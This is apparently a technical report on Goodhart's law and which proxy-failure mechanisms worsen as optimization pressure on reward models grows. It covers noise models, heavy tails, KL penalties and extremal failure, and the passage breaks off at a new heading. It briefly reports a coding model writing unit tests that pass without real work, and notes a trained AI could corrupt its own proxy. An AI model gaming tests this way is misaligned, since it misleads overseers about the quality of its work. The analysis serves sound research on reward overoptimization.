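# Which Goodhart mechanisms grow worse as optimization power grows

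## Proxies, optimization power and the four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone works to raise the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a particular way of counting its money) that had shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account of the episode, that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that had become targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." He meant it as a throwaway joke.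 The wording most people now quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities Goodhart's law concerns can be real and statistically significant, yet depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

The goal, G, is what a designer wants, and usually nobody can measure it directly. The proxy, M, is the measure that someone optimizes in its place. In machine learning, the trainer optimizes a policy, meaning a model or agent that produces outputs, and the proxy is the score an evaluator gives those outputs. The evaluator may be a person, a suite of software tests, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on examples of human preferences to score outputs. Optimization power is how hard, or how ably, the policy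 or its trainer pursues that score. Whether more optimization power does harm depends on why the proxy diverges from the goal, which can happen for more than one reason.

### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished four ways a proxy fails in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). Most of his examples use height as a proxy for basketball ability, as a scout would if he recruited by height alone.

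*Regressional* failure comes from noise in the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but so do many traits that height doesn't measure, and a scout who selects only for height leaves those to chance. Garrabrant points out that the best player of the time was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m), while a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. In the simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus noise. A candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and noise in its favor, so G is predictably lower than M suggests. Regression to the mean and the winner's curse are older names for cases of this.

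*Extremal* failure happens when optimization reaches states unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, grew to 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. The link between height and ability among ordinary men does not extend to him.

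*Causal* failure requires someone to act on the proxy. In Garrabrant's example, basketball ability is the proxy and height is the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people play basketball well, and takes up basketball. With height as the proxy and ability as the goal, an equivalent case is a coach who gives every player very thick soles. This raises measured height without changing ability, so the team plays no better.

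*Adversarial* failure needs a second agent with its own aims. For example, players who want a professional contract may lie about their height because the scout relies on that number.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalize the scheme further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They describe a regulator who cannot see the goal value G(s) of a state s and therefore admits only states whose proxy value M(s) reaches some threshold c. Raising c applies selection pressure, which alone is enough to produce the regressional and extremal kinds. They divide the extremal kind into "model insufficiency" and "change in regime". In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that fits well enough in the observed range, as a straight line fits a gentle curve, but selection moves to states where the neglected terms are large. In a change in regime, the proxy is right where people observed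 it, but a different relationship holds past some boundary. Their example is an instrument that reads low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance.

The causal kind occurs when the regulator intervenes on a shared cause of the metric and the goal, on an intermediate link between them, or on the metric itself, as a teacher does who changes the grades. This can happen even when the regulator has no false beliefs. A builder with a correct model of the wind can put up so many windmills that they alter the wind. The adversarial kind covers agents who know the regulator's metric and exploit it for their own ends, as well as agents who respond to an incentive that the regulator created. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a "cobra effect", after the story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

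Regressional and extremal failure are easy to confuse, since in both the highest-scoring option disappoints. Garrabrant separates them with a thought experiment in which M and G follow two correlated bell curves, and we draw many points and keep the one with the highest M. More draws give a higher G on average, without limit, although G lags behind M. If we remove every point outside a large circle around the centre, almost nothing changes for a moderate number of draws. With an enormous number, the winning point lies close to the edge of the circle where M is highest, and G is back at its average there because the boundary, rather than the correlation, now determines G at the winning point.

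### What counts as more optimization power

The simplest way to optimize harder is to select from more candidates. In best-of-n sampling one draws n outputs from a policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest scorer. To put n on a common scale with other methods, researchers usually convert it to a KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

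KL = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ], averaged over outputs y that π produces.

The divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural. Hilton and Gao (2022) explain in an OpenAI post that if sampling continues until an output falls in a chosen subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that a single draw lands there. Ten nats therefore corresponds to accepting about one output in 22,000.

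The standard formula for best-of-n is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, which is why Hilton and Gao consider the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although it is often quoted as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, the chance of returning the good output approaches certainty and the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats. The bound is close when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is often the case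 for long free-text answers but not for yes-or-no answers.

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the policy towards outputs that earned a high score. Each step starts from where the last one ended, so training can reach outputs that the starting policy would almost never have produced. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can drift in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the goal, which still increases KL, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a sound scale within one method but should not be relied on to compare methods.

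A more capable policy is a third form of optimization power, one that can't be measured in nats. With the same number of samples or training steps, a stronger model starts from better outputs and may be able to carry out strategies that a weaker one cannot. This does not necessarily act like extra selection. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of two sizes, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and they judged their models too weak for adversarial failure to appear. Capability may matter more because it makes a new failure mechanism possible than because it speeds up one already at work.

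Some doubt that optimization power could be measured on a single scale, even in principle. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring it by the share of possible states that rank at least as high in the optimizer's preferences as the one it reaches, with a smaller share meaning more power. By this measure, n bits of optimization are equivalent to taking the best of 2ⁿ random draws. Manheim objects in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019) that real optimizers rarely work by random draws. Gradient descent, the method behind most machine learning, examines one neighbourhood after another and never ranks the whole space. If one optimizer searches a small region finely and another searches coarsely and finds a far better state, the second is clearly more powerful, but Manheim does not know how to express that as a number.

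He adds that a long search is not evidence of overoptimization, because the search may just be inefficient, and that unusually extreme proxy values are a better warning. He also says that causal failure can occur under very little optimization pressure. Someone trying to fill a cup can cause an extremal failure by overfilling it, or a causal failure by moving it to catch more water and breaking it against a wall.

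### Three senses of "worse"

Suppose a proxy score is the sum of the goal value and noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread. The expected goal value is then half the score, so it is 1 for an option that scores 2, and 2 for an option that scores 4. Selecting the higher-scoring option doubles both the expected goal value and the expected gap between score and goal. Harder selection therefore increases the error for anyone who uses the score as a forecast, but it still yields a better option on average.

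That growing shortfall is one sense in which a Goodhart effect can worsen. Another is that each additional unit of optimization improves true quality by less. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models true quality as normally distributed with standard deviation σ and proves that a policy which moves K nats from its start can gain at most σ√(2K). The first nat can add up to 1.4σ, whereas the step from nine nats to ten raises the ceiling by only 0.23σ. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy's errors, so the ceiling also applies to a proxy that ranks every output correctly. Because returns diminish even with a perfect proxy, diminishing returns are weak evidence that a proxy is failing.

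The most important sense of "grow worse" is that the goal itself falls, so that more optimization power produces less of what the designer wanted. This report calls that negative scaling. Overoptimization is the stretch over which the proxy still rises while the goal declines. The goal can decline from its peak and remain well above where it started, so comparing only the first and last points of a run may miss the decline.

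The three don't always occur together. A scout who interviews ten times as many candidates will probably find a taller and better player, but one whose height overstates his ability by more. The longer search leads to a worse player only if it goes as far as Wadlow. Much of the disagreement over whether Goodhart's law "gets worse with scale" is between people who are thinking of different items in this list.

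Theorists have drawn similar distinctions, but their terms do not quite match. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, draw finer distinctions. In their "benign" case, the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options approaches zero, but the expected goal keeps rising towards its maximum. In their "weak" case, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in their "strong" case, it approaches its minimum. Negative scaling is a looser condition than their "strong" case, since a goal can fall without approaching its minimum.

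The correlation between a proxy and its goal, which is the obvious thing to monitor, can fall for a benign reason. Candidates who have all passed a very high threshold have similar scores, so most of the difference between their scores is noise. The proxy no longer helps rank candidates within the selected group, but selecting that group may still have been right. A falling correlation therefore doesn't show whether the threshold is too high.

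### Garrabrant's ranking and its critics

Garrabrant considered regressional failure "by far the most benign" of the four, but also the hardest to avoid, because it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal differ. If nothing else is wrong, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice. Regressional failure therefore always produces a shortfall but, on his account, never negative scaling. His account depends on the noise being well behaved, an assumption that later models drop.

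Garrabrant thought extremal failure could be managed by choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that it belongs to a different domain. Causal failure does not arise if one samples worlds and picks those where the proxy is high, instead of forcing the proxy up. For example, someone who chooses among finished algorithms by their test scores does not change how any of them performs, and so runs no causal risk. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal failure, but there is now one involving coding agents. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a language model that is told to add unit tests, small programs that check a piece of code, and writes tests that pass without the development effort that normally accompanies them. This is a causal failure because the tests are a sign of good code and do not produce it.

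He had little to offer against adversarial failure. He suggested keeping the proxy secret, which may work against ordinary people but is unlikely to work against a much more intelligent adversary. He also suggested choosing a proxy so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that adversaries have no room to influence the result, but he warned that this was not a good plan. He thought adversarial failure was the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation. Goodhart's later work is at least consistent with that view. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who bear a cost to alter the data that a prediction algorithm will use to judge them.

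These arguments all rest on definitions and examples, not measurements. They give a reasonable first guess about which mechanisms a stronger optimizer makes worse.

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* denies that regressional failure is Goodhart's law. If seven-foot basketball players are on average better than players who are 6 feet 3, height is an imperfect guide for a scout, but no worse at the top of the range than elsewhere. This seems right for well-behaved noise. People keep disagreeing about it because "worse" can mean that the true value falls further short of the proxy, which does happen, or that choosing the higher proxy score stops being sound advice, which doesn't. The category is still worth keeping, because whether that advice stays sound depends on the noise.

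The same critic finds "adversarial" too broad and observes that it refers to agents, whereas the other categories are statistical. It is hard to prove that categories defined in such different terms are mutually exclusive or complete. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that the forms "often occur together", and they describe adversaries as working through the other three, by pushing the system into extreme states, adding to the noise or changing the causal structure. Garrabrant notes that extreme states are especially convenient for an adversary because there are few of them to manipulate. Gao and colleagues also see an overlap, treating causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure and expecting the two to look alike in their data.

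Manheim replied to the critic that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. "Adversarial" therefore describes who broke the link between proxy and goal, while the other labels describe how it broke. A player who lies about his height, for example, is an adversary who manipulates the metric. This distinction also shows that the question of scaling is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whose optimization power is growing. A scout who selects harder gives players more reason to lie, but how far reported heights drift from true ones depends on the players' skill at lying. When a trained AI system is itself the agent with other aims, the same model has both the power that pursues the proxy and the power that corrupts it.

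Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, would replace the scheme with one that sorts failures by which part of a causal model the optimizer got wrong. Extremal failure becomes a mistake about a functional relationship, and adversarial failure becomes a case of the environment changing between learning and acting. This describes all the failures in a uniform vocabulary, which answers the critic. But it also groups changes that happen by chance with changes that happen because someone is watching the metric, and there is reason to expect only the second kind to grow as the stakes rise.

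Writers also use the four names loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* calls a failure "extremal" when more optimization past a threshold makes outcomes worse, and it classifies 2,243 agent runs with hollow implementations as extremal. Many of those could be metric manipulation under the original definitions. A more serious problem is that if "extremal" simply means that more optimization does harm, then extremal failure grows worse with optimization power by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can show which failures grow worse only if each name refers to a mechanism and doesn't specify the outcome.

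## Models of noisy selection: when regressional error stays harmless and when it does not

The basic noise model of regressional failure is M = G + X, where M is the score, G is the goal, and X is an error that is independent of G and has the same distribution for every option. Nobody manipulates the score, and no option lies in a region where the scoring rule changes. So if harder selection lowers the goal in this model, the cause must be the shapes of the distributions of G and X.

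### Normal noise

Suppose G is normal with mean μ, and X is normal with mean zero. An option with score m can have goal value g only if its error is m − g. The probability of g given m is therefore proportional to the product of two bell curves, one in g and one in m − g. That product is another bell curve, centred at

E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

The fraction is the share of variation in scores that comes from the goal. It does not depend on m, so the expected value of the goal rises linearly with the score, however high the score is.

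In a best-of-n search with μ = 0 and both variances equal to 1, the fraction is one half. The highest of n standard normal draws averages 1.77 for n = 16, 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 4.86 for n = 1,000,000. Scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning scores average 2.50, 4.58 and 6.88. Half of each average is goal (1.25, 2.29 and 3.44) and half is error, so the value of the chosen option and the disappointment both nearly triple from the smallest search to the largest.

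More noise slows the improvement in the goal as n grows but doesn't reverse it. The winner's expected goal value is ρ times what a perfect proxy would give, where ρ is the correlation between M and G. With a correlation of 0.1, the winner's expected goal value still rises with n, but it is only a tenth of the best available option's.

The error need not be exactly normal, as long as the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal, uniform and exponential errors all meet this condition. Suppose one option is worth 2 and another is worth 1. To score 10, the better option needs an error of 8 and the worse one needs 9. To score 11, they need errors of 9 and 10. If the log density never curves upward, going from 10 to 11 reduces the worse option's probability density by at least as large a factor as the better option's. A higher score is therefore never evidence of a lower true value,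 whatever distribution the goal has.

Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Its illustration, reproduced in the forum entry *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options that are all truly worth zero and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts the figure at about 2 for 30 options. Considering more options does the chooser no harm here, since all are worth the same, but it makes the forecast for the chosen option worse. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recomputed the cases in which the true values differ and confirmed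 that disappointment shrinks as those values move further apart.

### Heavier tails

Whether regressional error stays harmless depends on how fast large errors become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why by considering the most likely way to reach a very high total of goal plus error. Of the normal draws that land at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. Extreme values of either component are so rare that a very high total most likely combines a moderate amount of goal with a moderate amount of error. Under a heavy tail, each further unit reduces the probability by a smaller factor than the one before, so a very high total most likely comes almost entirely from one component. If the error has the heavier tail, that component is the error.

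In one example, the goal is still standard normal, but the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution has variance 3, and far from zero its density is roughly proportional to the inverse fourth power of the error. The expected goal rises to about 1.0 at a score near 3.5, then drops to 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. For a large score m, it is close to 4/m. The table gives the expected goal of the winning option in best-of-n searches, with approximate values in the last column.

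| Draws | Perfect proxy | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 3 | Student's t error, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 2.43 | 0.03 |

With 16 draws, the two errors of variance 3 do about equal damage. With a million, the heavy-tailed error eliminates almost all of what the search could have gained, so more search can make the result worse even when the error is pure noise.

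Thomas and Kwa call the limiting case "catastrophic Goodhart" and prove it in a companion post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. For independent G and X, the expected goal among options with M ≥ t returns to its unselected average as t grows, provided that:

- G has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that the chance that the sum of two independent errors exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single one does. In other words, a large sum almost always comes from one large term. Power laws and log-normal distributions qualify.
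- The tail of G is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(G > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

The proof writes the expected goal as an average over goal values g, each weighted by its ordinary probability times P(X > t − g), the chance that the error is large enough to bring the total above t. It then splits the range of g into four regions at −h, h and t − h, where h grows much more slowly than t. Between −h and h, the tail of X is so flat that P(X > t − g) is nearly the same for every g, so selection leaves the distribution of G there almost unchanged. Below −h, goal values are rare and need an even larger error to compensate. Between h and t − h, goal and error must both be fairly large, which for a subexponential error is much less likely than one huge error. Above t − h, the goal must reach the threshold nearly alone, and its lighter tail makes that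 too rare to matter, even after multiplying by the large value of g. This last step requires the more-than-linear gap. Only the region from −h to h contributes, and its contribution is the ordinary average of G.

Conversely, suppose P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero for the error X, as it does for normal or bounded errors. Then for any goal with a finite mean and no upper bound, the expected goal grows without limit as selection strengthens. Even a heavy-tailed error can be harmless if the goal's tail is sufficiently heavier, because strong selection then yields high goal values with almost no error.

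"Catastrophic" overstates the harm in one respect. The optimizer loses all its gains, but with independent error, selection never lowers the expected goal below its unselected average. For any fixed error x, the requirement M ≥ t becomes G ≥ t − x, and discarding the lowest values of G can only raise its mean.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the cases between these extremes, mostly with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. An exponential error produces their "weak" regime. The chance that an option whose true value is g passes a threshold m is then proportional to e^(λg), where 1/λ is the average error, so the relative chances of two options don't depend on m. Once the threshold is high enough, raising it further doesn't change the expected goal, which levels off at about 0.9 when the average error is 0.1.

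A power-law error produces the "strong" regime, in which M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers. If the density of the error falls as x^(−β), errors above x exceed it by x/(β − 2) on average, so the average excess grows with x. Suppose β = 3.5 and the threshold is 10. Options worth 1 that pass have an average score of 16, while options worth 0 that pass average 16.7, because their errors had to exceed 10 rather than 9. Raising the threshold then removes good options faster than bad ones.

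For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of the candidates as a rough limit on selectivity, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.99 would then justify keeping the top 14%, but not the top 1%. The rule is sensitive to its assumptions: when the goal also follows a power law, they calculate that the harmful regime begins only around the top one in four million, while the rule would put it near one in 256. They also report that a log-normal error seems to make the goal rise, fall and rise again, though they doubt the numerical accuracy of this result. Any second rise would be temporary, because a log-normal error meets Thomas and Kwa's conditions, under which the goal must eventually return to its average.

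### Penalties for moving too far

Developers of language models often try to limit this kind of damage with a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the trainer maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, so a larger β penalizes changes in behaviour more heavily. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policy can exceed any target score while staying within any KL limit above zero, however small.

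The construction shifts a small amount of probability to outputs with very high scores. Suppose the starting policy's score exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for t above 1. A new policy raises the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 15, while its KL divergence is about 0.02 nats, a thirtieth of the usual figure for best-of-4. If the new policy instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The divergence is roughly the probability moved times the logarithm of how rare those outputs were, and under a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than the scores. The goal's average value hardly changes if its own tail is light, because a small KL divergence can shift the mean of a light-tailed quantity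 only slightly.

When the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, the penalty works as intended. The best policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(M/β), which equals exp(G/β) times exp(X/β), so it tilts goal and error separately and the goal rises along with the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected goal then grows without limit as β approaches zero, if the goal has no upper bound.

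Proving that a policy exists does not show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy score and KL divergence would both grow during training, which might let the true goal improve too. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. They imagine a policy that can vary three things: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the proxy, and how large that error is. Once the average score is high, the policy can raise it further by giving up some quality in exchange for larger errors. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only very improbable text with modest scores. Using the best of it in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by a few hundredths of a point.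 Heavy-tailed noise is therefore a poor explanation for the falling reward curves that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and goal were dependent.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[ (π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1) ], averaged over outputs y that π produces.

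This divergence averages a power of the probability ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm, so a rare output whose probability has risen a billionfold dominates the result. For α = 2, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a divergence of 13.8 nats, and the version aimed at scores above a million has 18.4, so the divergence grows as a policy pushes the loophole further.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence caps the rise in the average proxy score. Their theorem covers tails no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, up to constants, which excludes power laws. For α = 2, however, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a cap whenever the proxy has finite variance, so the average score can rise by at most the proxy's standard deviation times √(exp(D₂) − 1). The best policy under a Rényi limit with α = 2 ignores outputs below some cutoff and weights the others in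 proportion to their distance above it, whereas the best policy under a KL limit weights outputs exponentially by score.

These results bound the proxy but not the goal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart because the winning score grows only as a power of log n. The score does grow that slowly, but an error with a tail of exp(−√x) falls within their theorem and also meets Thomas and Kwa's conditions, so with a normal goal and enough draws, the winner's expected goal still returns to average. A Rényi limit helps by keeping the policy among moderate scores, where the proxy is still informative, but someone has to decide which scores count as moderate. Clipping the proxy is a cruder fix, and Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to pursue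 very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### Error that depends on the goal

Independence is the weakest assumption so far. Thomas and Kwa drop it when they apply the model to human ratings of AI-written research plans. Ambitious plans probably vary more in true value and are harder to judge. Dependence could also help, since some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out the case in which goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c. The expected goal then grows in proportion to the threshold, with slope

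(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2c).

The numerator of the slope is the covariance between goal and proxy. If the two are jointly normal and positively correlated, stronger selection therefore always raises the expected goal, however strongly the error depends on the goal. The slope is negative only if the proxy was negatively correlated with the goal before selection. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance c is −1.5, the slope is −0.25. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that the goal varies more than the error, and they conclude that the light-tailed case stays benign even when the error depends on the goal.

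Light tails are not enough for that conclusion, which needs joint normality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every goal value, yet extreme scores come almost entirely from options with goal values between −1 and 1 and large positive errors. They put the limit of the expected goal at zero, but it is 1, because the options in that range with goal values closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. With either limit, the expected goal stops improving even though no tail is heavy.

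When the error depends on the goal, selection can also push the goal below its starting point, which cannot happen with independent noise. The companion post by Thomas and Kwa constructs an unbiased evaluator for which the expected goal falls without bound, and leaves it as an exercise to find a version in which the error's variance stays bounded. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such a version exists. In their example the goal is never positive, and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value. But the error's density falls roughly as the inverse fifth power of its size when the goal is zero, and closer to the inverse fourth power when the goal is very negative. The worst options are therefore the most likely to receive an enormous error, so a high enough threshold selects them. Checking the proxy's bias and variance at every level of quality would not reveal the problem.

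The limit is remote, though, because a goal value of −10 starts out about 22,000 times less likely than a value near zero, and its heavier tail offsets this only at thresholds tens of thousands of times the typical error. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on bias and variance, but a search of ordinary size would not come near the collapse it describes.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's own heavy-tailed example, the expected goal collapses much sooner. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors go with small goal values. As the score threshold m rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to m^−(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. They stress that a lighter tail makes the fall faster, the reverse of the independent case. This is true when optimization is measured by the threshold, but not when it is measured by the share of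 options selected. That share also shrinks as m^−(b−1), and in the limit the expected goal equals it. Selecting the top 1% therefore leaves an expected goal of about 0.01, whatever the tail.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) infers from this literature that the "strong" regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, since real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for better outcomes. The theorems support a weaker claim, that a good correlation does not rule out the strong regime. Unbounded collapse also requires the worst options to have the heaviest error tails, and the theorems do not show that this arrangement is more common than a harmless one.

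### Correcting the score with Bayes' rule

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers "just use Bayes" as a response to regressional error, which means replacing each score with the expected goal given that score and choosing the option with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler recommend the same remedy for the optimizer's curse, and it removes the predictable disappointment if the prior and the error model are right.

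Whether the correction also improves the choice depends on the noise. If every option has the same normal error distribution, the correction shrinks every score toward the mean by the same proportion, so the same option wins. If the error distributions differ between options, the order can change. With a standard normal prior, a score of 10 with error variance 9 shrinks to 1, while a score of 3 with error variance 1 shrinks to 1.5, so the option with the lower score is the better choice. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the goal is standard normal and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal odds. Anyone who knows this can tell from the score which error occurred and subtract it. With 16 options, choosing by raw score selects the best of the half or so that received +10, for an expected goal value of about 1.4, while choosing by corrected score selects the best of all 16, for 1.77.

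Bayes' rule also prevents the reversal under heavy-tailed noise. In the Student's t example, the expected goal peaks at about 1.0, at a score near 3.5, so a Bayesian prefers an option that scores 3.5 to one that scores 100. More candidates can't hurt a Bayesian, who can ignore the extreme ones, but they can't raise the expected goal above about 1.0 either.

To do this, a Bayesian must know the tail of the error distribution, which is the part that takes the most data to learn. In that example, errors of 10 or more occur about twice in a thousand options, compared with about once in a hundred million if the error were normal with the same variance. If he checks a few hundred options against the true goal, he may see no such error and assume normality. He would then estimate the expected goal value of an option scoring 10 as 2.5, when it is really 0.4, and would keep choosing the highest score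 with full confidence.

Demski and Garrabrant note that the calculation is often intractable and can be trusted only if the prior gives some weight to the way the world actually is. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) likewise points out that Smith and Winkler's guarantee fails when the assumed prior is not the true one, and offers a hierarchical prior as a partial fix. A model with such a prior estimates the spread of true values from many comparable cases. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a retrospective blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both took this approach. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies it to collections of experiments, with a separate shrinkage factor for each.

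The method suits experiments because their sample sizes indicate how noisy each estimate is. A reward model has no equivalent figure, and it gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating the measurement doesn't help estimate its error. That requires independent judgements of the goal, which are scarcest for the unusual outputs that strong optimization finds.

### Whether heavy-tailed failure is still regressional

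Thomas and Kwa classify their result as regressional, which is correct under the definition by mechanism because the noise has the same distribution at every score. Garrabrant's view that regressional failure is benign therefore needs a condition on the tail. Demski and Garrabrant write that the four kinds tend to appear in order as optimization power rises, with the regressional kind first. The shortfall fits this order because it is present from the first draw, but the reversal under heavy tails can appear very late.

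Failure in the heavy-tailed case could arguably be called extremal, because a rising line fitted to moderate scores fails at higher ones, just as it would if the proxy had left its valid range. A curve of goal against optimization power may not distinguish the two, but their remedies differ. In the heavy-tailed case, a selector could avoid the failure with better information about the error's distribution, whereas if the proxy's relation to the goal changes in a new region, the selector needs information about that region. Majka and El-Mhamdi's coupling and the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues are closer to the extremal kind, because in them the error's distribution depends on which options the search reaches.

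If an experiment shows that selecting for higher scores lowers the expected value of the goal below its level before selection, independent noise cannot be the only cause, whatever its distribution.

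## Models of extreme states: why extremal failure can reverse the gains

Unlike independent noise, extremal failure can push the goal below its starting level, even when the proxy matches the goal almost perfectly for every option examined so far. Demski and Garrabrant relate the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They consider extremal failure harder to anticipate because there may be no sign of it under weak optimization.

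Model insufficiency is the gradual form of the two that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Suppose x bags of fertilizer add x − x²/20 tonnes to a harvest, and a farmer who has never used more than two bags assumes that every bag adds a tonne. At two bags, he is off by only 0.2 tonnes. The true gain peaks at 5 tonnes with ten bags and falls back to zero at twenty. At thirty bags, he loses 15 tonnes when he expected to gain 30. Very precise measurements at one and two bags would have revealed the curve.

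A change in regime comes without such warning. A steam engine delivers more power as boiler pressure rises, until the boiler bursts, and engineers can't work out the bursting pressure from power readings at ordinary pressures, however many they take.

### A boundary that overrides a correlation

Garrabrant's thought experiment restricts two correlated bell curves to a circle. In a numerical version, M and G are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and all points more than 5 units from the centre are discarded. This removes about one point in 5,000, so the correlation measured on an ordinary sample would still be 0.8.

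For a given proxy value M, the goal G averages 0.8M as long as that point lies inside the circle. The line G = 0.8M meets the circle where M² + 0.64M² = 25, at a proxy value of about 3.9 and a goal value of about 3.1. Beyond that point, G can be at most √(25 − M²). The goal therefore rises with the proxy to roughly 3.1, then falls back to its overall average of 0 at M = 5.

This calculation ignores the spread around the average. At any given M, goal values have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the circle starts to cut off the highest ones before the line reaches the edge. Including the spread makes the expected goal peak lower and earlier, at about 2.7 for a proxy value near 3.65. A best-of-n search with 10,000 draws typically ends there. With 100 million draws, the winner typically scores about 4.5 on the proxy and has an expected goal value of about 2.0, which is about a quarter lower than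 with 10,000 draws.

The goal doesn't fall below its average only because the rightmost point of a circle is level with the centre. If the boundary were an ellipse tilted down to the right, the point with the highest M would have a negative G, and a long enough search would do worse than picking at random.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

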